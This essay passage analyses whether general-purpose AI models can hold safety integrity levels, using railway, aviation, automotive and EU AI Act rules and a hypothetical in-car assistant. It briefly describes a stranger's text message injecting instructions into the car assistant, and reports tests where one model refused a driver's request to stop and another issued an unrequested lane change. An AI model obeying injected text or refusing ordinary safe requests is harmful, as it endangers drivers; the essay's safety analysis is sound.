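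European railway signalling extends the idea to entire safety cases. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the latest edition of the standard for safety-related signalling electronics, applies to generic products, systems that define a class of applications, and systems for one specific application. The maker of a device that detects trains on a section of track can write a generic product safety case once, and later projects can rely on it. However, under guidance from CRR, Ireland's railway regulator, only the safety case for the specific application is grounds for acceptance, with the generic cases as support.

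In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve an article such as a radio against a technical standard order, which sets minimum performance for that type of equipment. An operating system can't get this approval because the orders apply to avionics functions and the hardware that goes with them, as Marty Gasiorowski, a certification manager at Honeywell, explained in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005). However, the FAA's circular *AC 20-148* (2004) offers developers a way to have the agency accept a software component that is only part of an aircraft system's software. If the code and its supporting data haven't changed, an integrator on a later project can claim full or partial credit for the work already done and, according to Aviation Today, doesn't need to see it.

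Few developers took this route at first. Jeppesen, a supplier of electronic charts, announced in October 2009 that it had received the second such letter ever issued (Jeppesen, 2009). Another circular, the FAA's *AC 20-170*, allows acceptance letters with data sheets for components of integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share the same computers.

### Operating systems and Linux

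Of the components that engineers have tried to assign integrity levels to, an operating system is the most like a general-purpose model. Its developers don't know which programs it will run, and it contains far more functions than any one product needs. Companies have achieved integrity levels for small operating systems that they designed for safety work. BlackBerry's QNX, for example, has a version certified to ASIL D and SIL 3. Linux is closer to a general-purpose model, because thousands of people wrote it without following a safety standard, and engineers who want to use it in safety equipment have to justify it afterwards.

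IEC 61508 leaves some room for this. A supplier can develop software according to the standard, point to a documented record of successful use, or have existing software assessed. The record must cover a specific configuration with restricted and specified functions, so that route doesn't suit an operating system that changes every few weeks. In 2016 IEC added a technical specification on reusing existing software for all or part of a safety function.

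A 2002 study for HSE concluded that Linux would be broadly acceptable at SIL 1 and SIL 2, that SIL 3 might be feasible with more evidence, and that SIL 4 was impractical. An assessed product followed more than twenty years later. SIL2LinuxMP, an industry project that the Open Source Automation Development Lab ran in the second half of the 2010s, aimed at SIL 2 but did not produce a certified system. Since 2019, the Linux Foundation's ELISA project has developed methods and documents for companies that want to certify products containing Linux, but it doesn't certify Linux itself. In 2024 the car software company Elektrobit announced a favourable assessment of a Linux-based product for uses up to ASIL B and SIL 2. The product relies on separate software to supervise the Linux kernel. Red Hat announced in 2025 that its in-car version of Linux had gained an ASIL B certificate as a safety element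 out of context.

These results partly support the view, since a large general-purpose component not written for safety can hold a middle grade. But the companies obtained that grade for particular versions under particular restrictions, and they had to show only a narrow property. An operating system must stop one program from overwriting another's memory or using up its processor time. This property is the same in every product, because engineers can define it without knowing whether the programs steer a car or play music.

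It is hard to find an equivalent for a model. The requirement "understand the request correctly" depends on who is asking and what will follow. The requirement "choose only from this list of commands" is easy to define in general, but a few lines of ordinary code outside the model can enforce it, and the integrity level then applies to that code instead of the model. A claim about the model itself would have to cover how often it picks the wrong command from the list.

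### The specimen's safety manual

Suppose the provider offers the specimen for one assumed function, turning a spoken request into one command from a list the integrator supplies. The provider assumes one safety requirement, that the model issues no command the user did not request, and claims ASIL A for it. The function, the level and the results below are illustrative. The provider could state the following assumptions of use in its safety manual.

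| Assumption of use | Who can check it | Result for the car assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The receiving software rejects commands that are not on the list and values outside set limits | Carmaker, by testing its own code | Met |
| Any malfunction rated above ASIL A has a separate safeguard | Carmaker, from its hazard analysis | Fails for the seat until the carmaker adds a controller |
| The vehicle stays safe if the model answers late, refuses or does not answer | Carmaker, by tests with the model disconnected | Met if the ordinary controls still work |
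| The user can cancel any command at once | Carmaker, by trials with drivers | Met for cruise control, through the brake pedal |
| No text from outside the vehicle reaches the model while vehicle commands are on | Carmaker, by tracing its data | Fails if the assistant also reads out messages |
| The model has the version and settings that the manual names | Provider; the carmaker only if it holds a fixed copy | Open |
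| Requests resemble those the provider used in testing | Neither alone | Open |

The provider first tests the model against the assumed requirement, has the work reviewed and publishes the manual. The carmaker then compares the provider's claim with its own hazard analysis. The radio is rated QM and needs no claim, and the cruise control is rated ASIL A, which matches the claim. The seat is rated ASIL C, which is higher than the claim, so the carmaker has to add the separate seat controller, and an independent assessor examines it.

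The carmaker then checks the other assumptions and finds that the assistant reads incoming text messages aloud, so a stranger could send the model an instruction. The carmaker must either route the messages through a different program or disable vehicle commands while the model reads them. It must also cover whatever the provider's requirement leaves out, such as the speech recogniser, which may mishear the driver before the model gets any text.

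Tests of a prototype show why the assumption about late or missing answers is necessary. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program in which a speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words, a language model selects a script and the script operates the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models in a sandbox. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average from speech to script and 4.5 seconds at worst. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 95 metres in 3.1 seconds and 140 metres in 4.5 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, once took 105 seconds.

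Two of the failures concern content. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, replied that it could not assist with the request. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the recogniser returned an empty transcript for a request to slow down and move to the right lane, but the model still chose a lane change to the left. The provider's assumed requirement forbids such unrequested commands. Feakins and colleagues present the tests as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do, and newer models may do better. The refusal matters even if it is rare. A software safety manual should name the safe state to which the program reverts when something goes wrong. Refusing is usually the safe state for a chat app, but it is a dangerous failure when a driver wants the car to stop.

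ISO 26262 also requires the integrator to deal with any functions in an element that the vehicle doesn't need. According to ZVEI, the integrator can have the compiler strip unused code, or monitor the program's flow to make sure that code never runs. Neither method works on a model, because the ability to write poems or answer questions about medicines has no separate block of code to remove or monitor. The carmaker can only limit what reaches the model and what its output can do, so the level depends mostly on the assumptions about lists, limits and outside text.

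### The new AI standard for cars

ISO's specification for AI in road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), does not offer a way to grade a model in advance. It excludes hazard analysis and risk analysis and assigns them to the engineering of the vehicle. ISO says uses of AI vary too much for it to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The specification instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

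*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, gives an example that starts with the vehicle and moves down to the model. The vehicle's analysts decide how many stop signs a self-driving car may miss per 1,000 miles. They use that figure, the camera's frame rate, and the car's speed and braking distance to derive a requirement for the model, which must detect a sign in the correct place in 95 percent of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres. Developers then collect data and train the model to meet this requirement. They report any conditions they find in which it falls short to the vehicle's engineers, who can add safeguards.

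That report on shortcomings closely resembles an assumption of use, so the two approaches could be combined at that point. They differ in timing, because Hawkins's developers had a target before they trained anything, while a carmaker that buys the specimen gets its figure, 95 percent or otherwise, from a model that somebody else has already finished. If the figure is too low, the carmaker can change the vehicle or the prompt, or pay for further training, but it can't change how the provider built the model.

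Two University of York papers address this view. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) consider engineers who integrate closed models into safety-critical systems. They note that the way developers build general-purpose models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are designed for a specific context. They extend the BIG argument, the group's safety case for a whole system, to separate the questions that arise from the general model from those that arise from its use. In *I'm Sorry Driver*, Feakins and colleagues call this a dual challenge, in which the integrator has to assure an upstream model in a downstream context. They also find that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as people intend, although AI developers treat it as a central safety problem. Both papers make the integrator responsible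 for making the argument, whereas the view that a model can carry a level would return part of that responsibility to the provider.

### One motor in several cars

McDermid and colleagues doubt that analysis out of context saves much effort even for hardware. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for vehicles. A carmaker could fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. The effect of a fault depends on the arrangement. A motor that surges on one front wheel may pull the car sideways, while one on the rear axle would push it forward. The supplier would have to analyse every arrangement, which McDermid and colleagues found more complex than analysing one actual design.

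A supplier can respond by narrowing the use that the level covers. If the motor's manual says that the level holds only for a single motor on the rear axle, the supplier has one arrangement to analyse, and buyers with other designs must do their own work. This shrinks the market. For the specimen, the manual above covers a model that picks commands from a list in a vehicle whose driver can cancel them. That use is manageable to analyse, but the level would apply to only a small fraction of the ten billion conversations a week. Each further function that the provider wants to cover needs its own assumed requirement, analysis and tests, so the effort grows with the variety of functions that makes the model worth buying.

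*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) calls the problem of missing context the framing trap, a term from the legal and computing scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues. Written assumptions help because an integrator can compare them with its own case and notice a mismatch, but only for circumstances the provider thought to mention.

### Assumptions that the integrator cannot check

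The last two rows of the specimen's manual are open for a reason that doesn't apply to most chips. If the model runs behind an API, the carmaker can't confirm which version answered a request. It can repeat its tests every night, but it can't inspect the weights, the numbers that training produced. Checking that requests resemble the provider's tests is even harder, because it requires comparing the provider's test data with the carmaker's data on how its drivers talk, and neither company may be willing to share.

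Buyers of certified components seldom see how they were designed, and the FAA's scheme for reusable software lets them take credit for the software without seeing its design. This is acceptable because someone else has examined the design. The 61508 Association recommends an independent assessment of the element, because an assessor at that stage can examine confidential design information and the detailed process. An assessor with similar access to the specimen could check the provider's test data, its version control and the claims in its manual. The specimen has had no such assessment, so the carmaker has only the provider's claims and its own black-box tests, as it would with any other unassessed closed model.

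An integrator can instead claim nothing about the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example safety case in which a company called RobotCorp uses an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp assures its own configured instance, including its permissions and oversight. It lists the agent as supplied, along with the internet and the law, among the things the case relies on but does not assure. This boundary is honest and suits a system whose safeguards would catch a bad output, but it does not support assigning a level to the model. If the safeguards are weak, the argument depends on a component that nobody has examined.

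Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build the models into AI systems. Under Annex XII, this documentation must include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can be built into, the acceptable use policy, input and output formats, integration instructions, and the type and origin of the training data. Providers may sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help demonstrate compliance. Signatories must keep the documentation current and retain old versions for ten years after the model's release. If an integrator needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, a signatory must normally supply it within 14 days, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

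An integrator could use these rules to ask for much of what a safety manual contains. But the Act's list doesn't require the provider to claim a level, describe how the model fails or state the conditions under which a claim would hold, so the carmaker would have to know which questions to ask. A carmaker that downloads an open model's weights can fix the version, which settles one of the two unresolved rows. It may know less about the model, though, because the AI Office exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from the documentation commitments unless the model poses systemic risk.

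*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, concludes that integrators have "suboptimal means" to examine the performance and safety problems they inherit. It attributes this to a lack of rules on how responsibility, information and access should pass down the supply chain. Requiring an assessed safety manual would be one such rule, and the industries described above already know how to apply it.

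### People who never see the manual

The engineer who asks the specimen for shutdown code could benefit from such a manual. The provider could supply part of the documentation that IEC 61508 requires for tools that generate code, and make full review of the code an assumption of use. The plant's staff can check that assumption because it concerns their own work. The manual would save them little work, but it would make clear that the provider claims no level for the code.

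When the parent with a feverish child uses the model, there is no integrator to check the stated assumptions. ISO 26262 gives the duty to validate assumptions to an integrator, who has a safety process and can reject the part. Small print under the chat window only tells the parent about that duty, and the parent has no safety process and no power to reject the part. If the assumption is "a pharmacist confirms any dose", a parent at two in the morning will probably neither read it nor meet it.

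The provider could treat itself as the integrator of its own chat app, as holders of the view in the previous section suggest, and check the assumption by finding out how many parents consult a pharmacist. If most do not, the assumption is false, and under the ordinary rules for a safety element out of context the claimed level lapses until the provider adds a safeguard or withdraws the function. Most of the specimen's billion weekly users reach it through the chat app, so for them a level based on stated assumptions holds only as far as the provider can enforce those assumptions itself.

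## The view that the worst reasonably foreseeable use should set the level

If the provider can't make users keep to its stated assumptions, it could plan for what they will do anyway. On this view, the provider lists the uses it can reasonably foresee, including those its terms forbid, and develops the whole model to the highest integrity level that any of them would require. That level still applies when a user ignores the manual, because the provider has already assumed that some users will.

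The argument combines two rules that engineers normally apply separately. The first requires analysts to consider uses that the maker did not intend, and the second gives shared software the highest integrity level of any function it performs.

### Misuse that a supplier should expect

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, defines intended use as use that follows the information supplied with a product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of usage. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Standing on a chair to change a light bulb is an example. In consumer safety, "reasonably foreseeable use" increasingly covers both categories.

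Makers of medical devices work to almost the same definition, which the Johner Institute, a consultancy, locates in clause 3.15 of the risk management standard ISO 14971. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, an entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS, includes notes that the users may be lay or professional and that the misuse may be intentional or unintentional. A supplier therefore can't exclude a use just because the user meant to break the rules.

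Reasonably foreseeable use has a limit. Device makers class acts beyond it as abnormal use, under which the Johner Institute lists gross negligence, sabotage and intentional disregard of safety information. Its example is a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms to stop them going off. The parent asking about a painkiller is well inside the limit. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon is harder to place, because the act resembles sabotage but is so predictable that providers test for it before release.

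ISO and IEC require the writers of standards to consider foreseeable misuse alongside intended use. They say design should take known behaviour into account, even though many suppliers feel their customers use products wrongly. They also say a designer should first make the product inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, which must not substitute for the other two. The specimen's terms of use are information for users, so excluding medical questions there does not remove the parent's question from the analysis.

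The standards for particular systems already apply this rule. Clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-1 requires analysts to look for hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including misuse and malevolent action. ISO 26262 has them consider foreseeable misuse by drivers. In both cases the analyst knows which system people might misuse.

In Guide 51, ISO and IEC ask the supplier to reduce the risk from each hazard to a tolerable level, and the supplier could use a different measure for each one. The guide does not make the worst use govern the whole product. The use of one level for all the hazards comes from the rule on shared software.

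### One set of weights

A mixed-criticality system runs functions of different integrity levels together. Suppose one controller runs a SIL 3 pressure trip and a SIL 1 alarm. Under clause 7.4.2.9 of IEC 61508-3, the developers must treat all of the controller's software as SIL 3 unless they can show adequate independence between the functions. They can show that neither function can overwrite the other's memory or take its processor time, or that the system controls any such interference. Clause 7.4.2.8 extends the rule to functions with no safety role, such as data logging.

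ISO 26262 has the same rule for software components with different ASILs. Part 6 requires the highest ASIL throughout unless the components meet the criteria for coexistence in clause 6 of Part 9. The main criterion is freedom from interference, which means that a fault in one component can't cause another to violate a safety requirement. The rule is needed because a badly written logging program could overwrite the pressure limit that the trip depends on. Developing everything to SIL 3 is expensive, so engineers build partitions and keep the SIL 3 part small.

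A provider can't partition the functions of a general-purpose model, because the same weights produce limericks, trip logic and advice on medicines. If the provider can't show that the functions are independent, they all take the highest level among them. This is the strongest engineering argument for the view, because it applies an existing rule to a property of every current general-purpose model.

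Interference, as the standards describe it, happens while software runs. The specimen's weights stay fixed while it answers, so writing a limerick in one conversation can't corrupt an answer about a dose in another. A provider could use this independence to argue for a lower level for limericks than for doses, but it would still have only one set of weights to develop, which must be good enough for the doses. The functions can also affect each other within one conversation, where text from one task can change another, as when a stranger's message reaches an assistant that can operate a car. And when the provider retrains the model to improve its poetry, its answers about medicines may change too.

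The argument is weaker where it relies on the word "function". The clause in IEC 61508-3 covers functions that the software is meant to implement, and nobody designed the specimen to work out doses for children. Guide 51 fills this gap only partly, because it makes the supplier responsible for the risk from a predictable use but lets the supplier meet that responsibility by preventing the use. If a provider reliably stops the model from giving doses, there is no dose function to grade. The view therefore bases the level on what the model will do in practice, which gives the provider a reason to limit what the model does.

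### Four steps applied to the specimen

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the uses that people can be expected to make of the model, whether or not the terms allow them.
2. Drop the uses that are not credible.
3. Grade each remaining use as if an engineer had assigned that function to the model.
4. Give the model the highest grade on the list.

To list the reasonably foreseeable uses, the provider can draw on its traffic, the complaints it receives, and published accounts of how people use similar products. Its terms of use are also evidence, because a provider rarely forbids a use it doesn't expect. Whether such a list can ever be complete is a separate question that depends on evidence about actual use.

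The second step needs a threshold. Guide 51 describes the uses to keep as readily predictable from the collective experience of end users, but gives no number. A cut-off based on frequency would remove very little, since a use that occurs once in a billion conversations would still happen ten times a week. The provider has to ask whether anyone would plausibly act on the output. On that test, the provider could drop the case of a passenger who tries to land an airliner by typing questions into the chat app, and would keep all three of the specimen's uses.

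The third step can follow the method for the pressure trip, with illustrative figures. Suppose a family asks about a child's dose once in two years, the parent follows every answer, and one dangerous overdose in a hundred is fatal. If every answer were dangerous, the child's risk of death would be 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year. Assume the tolerable risk for a member of the public is one in a million a year. The model may then give a dangerous answer with a probability of at most

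10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.005 = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

That is one answer in 5,000, which is in the SIL 3 band and matches the figure for the vessel's trip. If the parent checks the leaflet and catches nine dangerous answers in ten, the limit rises to one in 500, which is SIL 2. The level also depends on the other figures. It would be SIL 4 if one overdose in ten were fatal, and SIL 2 if one in a thousand were.

| Foreseeable use | Worst credible circumstances | Grade |
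|---|---|---|
| Limerick in the chat app | None that cause injury | None |
| Car assistant, radio | Wrong station | QM |
| Car assistant, driver's seat | Carmaker connects it without a separate controller | ASIL C |
| Drug dose in the chat app | Parent follows the answer without checking | SIL 3 |
| Shutdown code | Engineer installs it without review, and the plant has no relief valve | SIL 3 |

The shutdown row departs from the rules for tools in IEC 61508. The procedure treats the model as if it were part of the trip, because an engineer may skip the review.

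The last step produces SIL 3 for the specimen, but only because two uses share a scale. No official conversion exists between SILs and ASILs, so a provider whose list contained only the car seat and the drug dose would need another way to rank them. The maximum also depends heavily on the most extreme entry left after the second step. If the provider keeps help with biological weapons on the list, the severity exceeds what the SIL table was built for, and the drug dose no longer affects the result.

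A provider can lower the required level by adding a guard, a separate component that checks or blocks the model's outputs. If an independent guard stops nine in ten dangerous dose answers, the model needs to meet only SIL 2 for that use. Its overall level would stay at SIL 3, because the guard does nothing about the shutdown code. The provider has to deal with every SIL 3 use before the overall level falls. A second copy of the same model would be a poor guard, since it would probably make the same mistakes.

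### The EU's attempt at the same rule

European lawmakers came close to adopting this view. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for providers of high-risk AI systems on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The high-risk category has no grades within it, but like an integrity level, it determines how much rigor providers must apply.

A draft of the Act from the Council of the EU (2022), which represents the member states' governments, classified general-purpose systems by what people might do with them. Under Article 4b, any general-purpose system that someone could use as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have had to meet the high-risk requirements after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI. Every mention of "intended purpose" in those requirements was to mean possible use. The rule applied even to a pre-trained model that the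 customer would fine-tune. Providers would have assessed their own compliance.

Under Article 4c, Article 4b would not apply if the provider explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to prevent more of it, considering its scale and the seriousness of the risks. The specimen's provider could hardly deny having reason to suspect misuse if it received 100,000 questions about children's medicines each week, the illustrative figure used earlier, so its exclusion of medical uses would probably have failed.

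The Council of the EU adopted the text as its negotiating position on 6 December 2022. A week earlier BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of business associations, had objected that regulating general-purpose AI so broadly went against the logic of a risk-based law. Parliament and the governments dropped Article 4b in later negotiations. The final Act has a separate chapter of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, a category based partly on a model's reach, have further duties.

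For AI systems, the final Act returned to intended purpose, which it defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse separately. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Foreseeable misuse therefore affects how a provider manages a high-risk system, but doesn't decide whether the system is high-risk.

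Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly supports this view for general-purpose systems and others with several purposes. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, so the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not exclude them if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

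Paragraph 10 of the same draft keeps foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose "by definition". A product therefore doesn't become high-risk just because its provider knows people use it in a high-risk way, as long as all the provider's materials clearly and coherently exclude that use. The specimen's classification would depend on how its provider presents it. An exclusion in the terms won't help if the provider's website shows a parent asking about a fever, but it holds if every page steers people away from medical questions, even though the same number of parents may go on asking.

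The guidelines would not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post from a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a law firm's article on employment, still referred to draft guidance on 12 November. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

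The EU has made foreseeability a legal trigger in one narrow area. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes a ban, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry suggests that a provider relying only on contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. Lawmakers avoided the problem of grading by naming one harmful output and asking whether the provider has prevented it.

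| Text | What brings in a general-purpose system | Effect of a ban on medical uses in the specimen's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Council draft, 2022 | Someone could use it as a high-risk system | Fails if the provider has reason to expect misuse |
| AI Act, 2024 | The provider's intended purpose is high-risk | Counts, together with the provider's other materials |
| Commission's draft guidelines, 2026 | Broad presentation without consistent exclusions | Holds only if all the materials agree with it |
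| New ban on certain images, 2026 | The output is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Not relevant to medicines; terms alone are weak evidence |

The other two uses fit this law less well. The trip would run ordinary code, so the model that wrote the code is not a safety component of the plant. The carmaker's assistant could be a safety component, but the Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to vehicle approval law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) describes the aim of the product rules as covering AI that affects the safety of regulated products without burdening low-risk ones. A carmaker or other company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

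American law on medical devices also depends on intended use. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman and colleagues (2025) tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, neither of which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised to support clinical decisions. Across a range of clinical scenarios, both readily gave the kind of advice that the FDA regulates as a device function.

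Weissman and colleagues' results support the view that foreseeable use should set the level, since they are evidence that a model can perform a regulated function its maker never claimed for it. The researchers did not measure how often people ask for such advice or how much harm a wrong answer does, so the results help more with listing uses than with grading them. The two models they tested are also old, and later ones may refuse more often or answer better.

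### Every capable model gets the top grade

The specimen reached SIL 3 because it can answer questions about medicines and write control code. Any other capable general-purpose model can do both, so all of them would get at least the same grade. The grade would not help a carmaker choose between two models or a regulator with limited staff decide which to examine first. It would also be costly, because a grade derived from use in a chemical plant would apply to a model that people use mostly for emails and homework.

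Supporters can reply that a uniform result isn't necessarily a mistake. An integrity level depends on what a function demands, and no one considers DAL A useless because every airliner's flight controls get it. If all capable models give parents drug doses, they should all meet the requirement for that use. The grade also shouldn't fall when a provider makes the model more accurate, just as a safety trip's SIL doesn't fall when its maker fits a better sensor.

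The comparison with flight controls holds only in part. Aircraft designers assign DAL A to the flight controls and DAL E to the reading lights, so they can still use the grades to decide where to concentrate effort within the aircraft. A provider that assigns a single maximum level to a model loses that guidance. It could recover some of it by keeping the separate grades from the third step and using them to decide where to test most heavily. Answers about doses would have to meet the SIL 3 target, and limericks would have no target. The provider could grade testing and guards this way, but not training, because it trains all the weights together.

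Providers can also differentiate their products by restricting them. A translation app built on the specimen, with a guard that passes only translations, would have fewer foreseeable uses and a lower maximum, although a mistranslated medicine label would still be on the list. The chat app would keep the higher grade. This reply is sound, but the grade then belongs to the app and its guard instead of the model, which brings the view close to the position that only a system in use can have a level. The two positions still differ on direct use, because this view requires the provider to analyse the parent's question even though the terms exclude it.

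### The model's share of the harm

Critics can also object that the procedure attributes to the model harm that other people and things help to cause. A kitchen knife doesn't have to meet an integrity level based on the worst thing a person could do with it. A wrong dose from the model hurts a child only if the parent gives it, and the parent could have found the same wrong dose on a website.

Part of this objection applies only to a crude version of the view. IEC 61508 allows credit for other layers of protection, and the drug-dose calculation took such credit when it counted a check of the leaflet and lowered the level from SIL 3 to SIL 2. But the provider doesn't know how many parents read the leaflet, so a cautious analyst would give no credit for that check until the provider had surveyed them.

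Credit for other layers does not answer the point about websites, which concerns what would have happened without the model. Supporters can answer it by grading the added, or marginal, risk, which is the harm that occurs with the model minus the harm that would occur if people had only the tools they already use. Safety engineering has precedents for such comparisons. ISO/IEC Guide 51 allows analysts to evaluate a risk by comparing a product with similar ones, and European railway standards recognise the principle that a new system should be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

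In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for AI models whose weights anyone can download. Their framework involves identifying a threat, considering the risk and defences that exist without such models, and then looking for evidence of the risk the models add. They applied it to earlier research on misuse and found that most studies did not provide enough evidence to establish the added risk.

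Illustrative figures for the parent's question show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose parents ask 100,000 such questions each week. Without the model, half of the parents would have asked a pharmacist, and 4 in 100,000 of them would have given a serious overdose. The other half would have guessed, and 36 in 100,000 of them would have given a serious overdose. With the model, the rate is 12 in 100,000 for both groups.

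| Parents who would otherwise have | Serious overdoses a week without the model | With the model | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a pharmacist (50,000) | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Guessed (50,000) | 18 | 6 | −12 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | −8 |

The model prevents eight serious overdoses a week, so it would get no integrity level if the level were based on added risk. But it still contributes to twelve a week, which is its total risk. The eight prevented are a good reason not to withdraw the model. The total matters more for setting an integrity level, because the level concerns rigor and a more rigorous developer could still prevent up to twelve more. Similarly, a plant that replaces a poor trip with a mediocre one has reduced its risk, but under IEC 61508 the new trip must still meet the level derived from the vessel.

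Averaging also obscures the four extra overdoses among families who would have asked a pharmacist. The model made those families less safe, and the benefit to other families doesn't protect them. A provider could direct parents to a pharmacist whenever one is available, which would lower the risk for that group without giving up the benefit for the rest.

Comparing the model with existing tools is more useful in the second step of the procedure, when the provider decides which uses to keep. The provider could drop a use if a search engine would help people just as much, with the same chance of error, and grade the remaining uses on their total risk. Under this rule the parent's question stays on the list, because some families are worse off with the model. The shutdown code probably stays too, because the model could give engineers at many plants the same faulty logic, which is less likely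 when each engineer writes the code alone.

For this to work, the provider must fix the set of existing tools in advance. If the comparison includes other general-purpose models, each provider can point out that parents would otherwise ask a competitor's chatbot, and every model would appear to add no risk. A baseline of leaflets, pharmacists and ordinary web search avoids this problem, but becomes harder to measure as fewer parents rely on those sources alone.

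## The view that aggregate exposure should set the level

Another view is that the level should rise with aggregate exposure, the total number of people, conversations or hours over which a model's failures can do harm. If the worst foreseeable use sets the level instead, a model with a thousand users gets the same level as the specimen, which has a billion. An error that occurs once in a billion conversations would happen every week with the specimen, though a small product might never make it. The provider can get the main figure this view needs by counting its own traffic.

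### Vehicles and flying hours

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, does not allow this kind of counting, because it leaves the number of vehicles out of the rating. Clause 6.4.3.6 of its part on hazard analysis (ISO, 2018) tells analysts to rate exposure as if every vehicle had the item being rated, so a carmaker can't claim a lower rating because only some vehicles do. This protects people who buy rare cars, who face the same danger as people who buy popular ones.

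Clause 6.4.2.7 covers a related mistake. An analyst who divides driving situations very finely will find each one rare and may assign the hazard too low an ASIL, so ISO recommends merging similar situations. The specimen's provider could make the same mistake by sorting dose questions by drug, age and language until every category looked negligible.

Under the car industry's method, if a family asks about a child's dose once in two years, the exposure rating would be E1. With the worst ratings for severity and controllability, that gives ASIL A, whether the app has a thousand users or a billion.

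Aviation regulators count hours of flight. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on assessing aircraft systems, includes a history of the strictest target, one failure in a billion flight hours. In the 1960s the British aviation authority needed a standard for Concorde. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million hours of flight, and estimated roughly that failures of aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them. All system failures together could therefore cause at most one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total for every possible hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

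10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This target is a rate, so it doesn't change with the number of aircraft, and the expected number of accidents grows as people fly more. The International Federation of Airworthiness relates the starting figure to the length of a human life. A life of 100 years is about 876,000 hours, which the federation considers consistent with an objective of one fatal accident per million hours.

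The FAA's verbal definition does depend on fleet size. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means that engineers do not expect it to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of that type. If a type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours, and a failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has an expected count of 0.09. With 10,000 aircraft the expected count is 0.9, which hardly fits the definition. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the 10⁻⁹ target to the total flying hours of a type, an explanation that fits the definition better than it fits the number's history.

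A design that meets the FAA's number still falls short if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and the agency states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. The strictest form of the aggregate view would apply the FAA's verbal definition to the specimen, so its provider would have to show that no fatal error should be expected over the model's total life, across all its users.

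### Individual and societal risk

Safety analysts distinguish individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies from a hazard in a year, from societal risk, which describes how often accidents kill a given number of people. Two identical chemical plants may pose the same individual risk to somebody standing at the fence, but an explosion at a plant beside a school would kill far more people than one at a plant in a desert.

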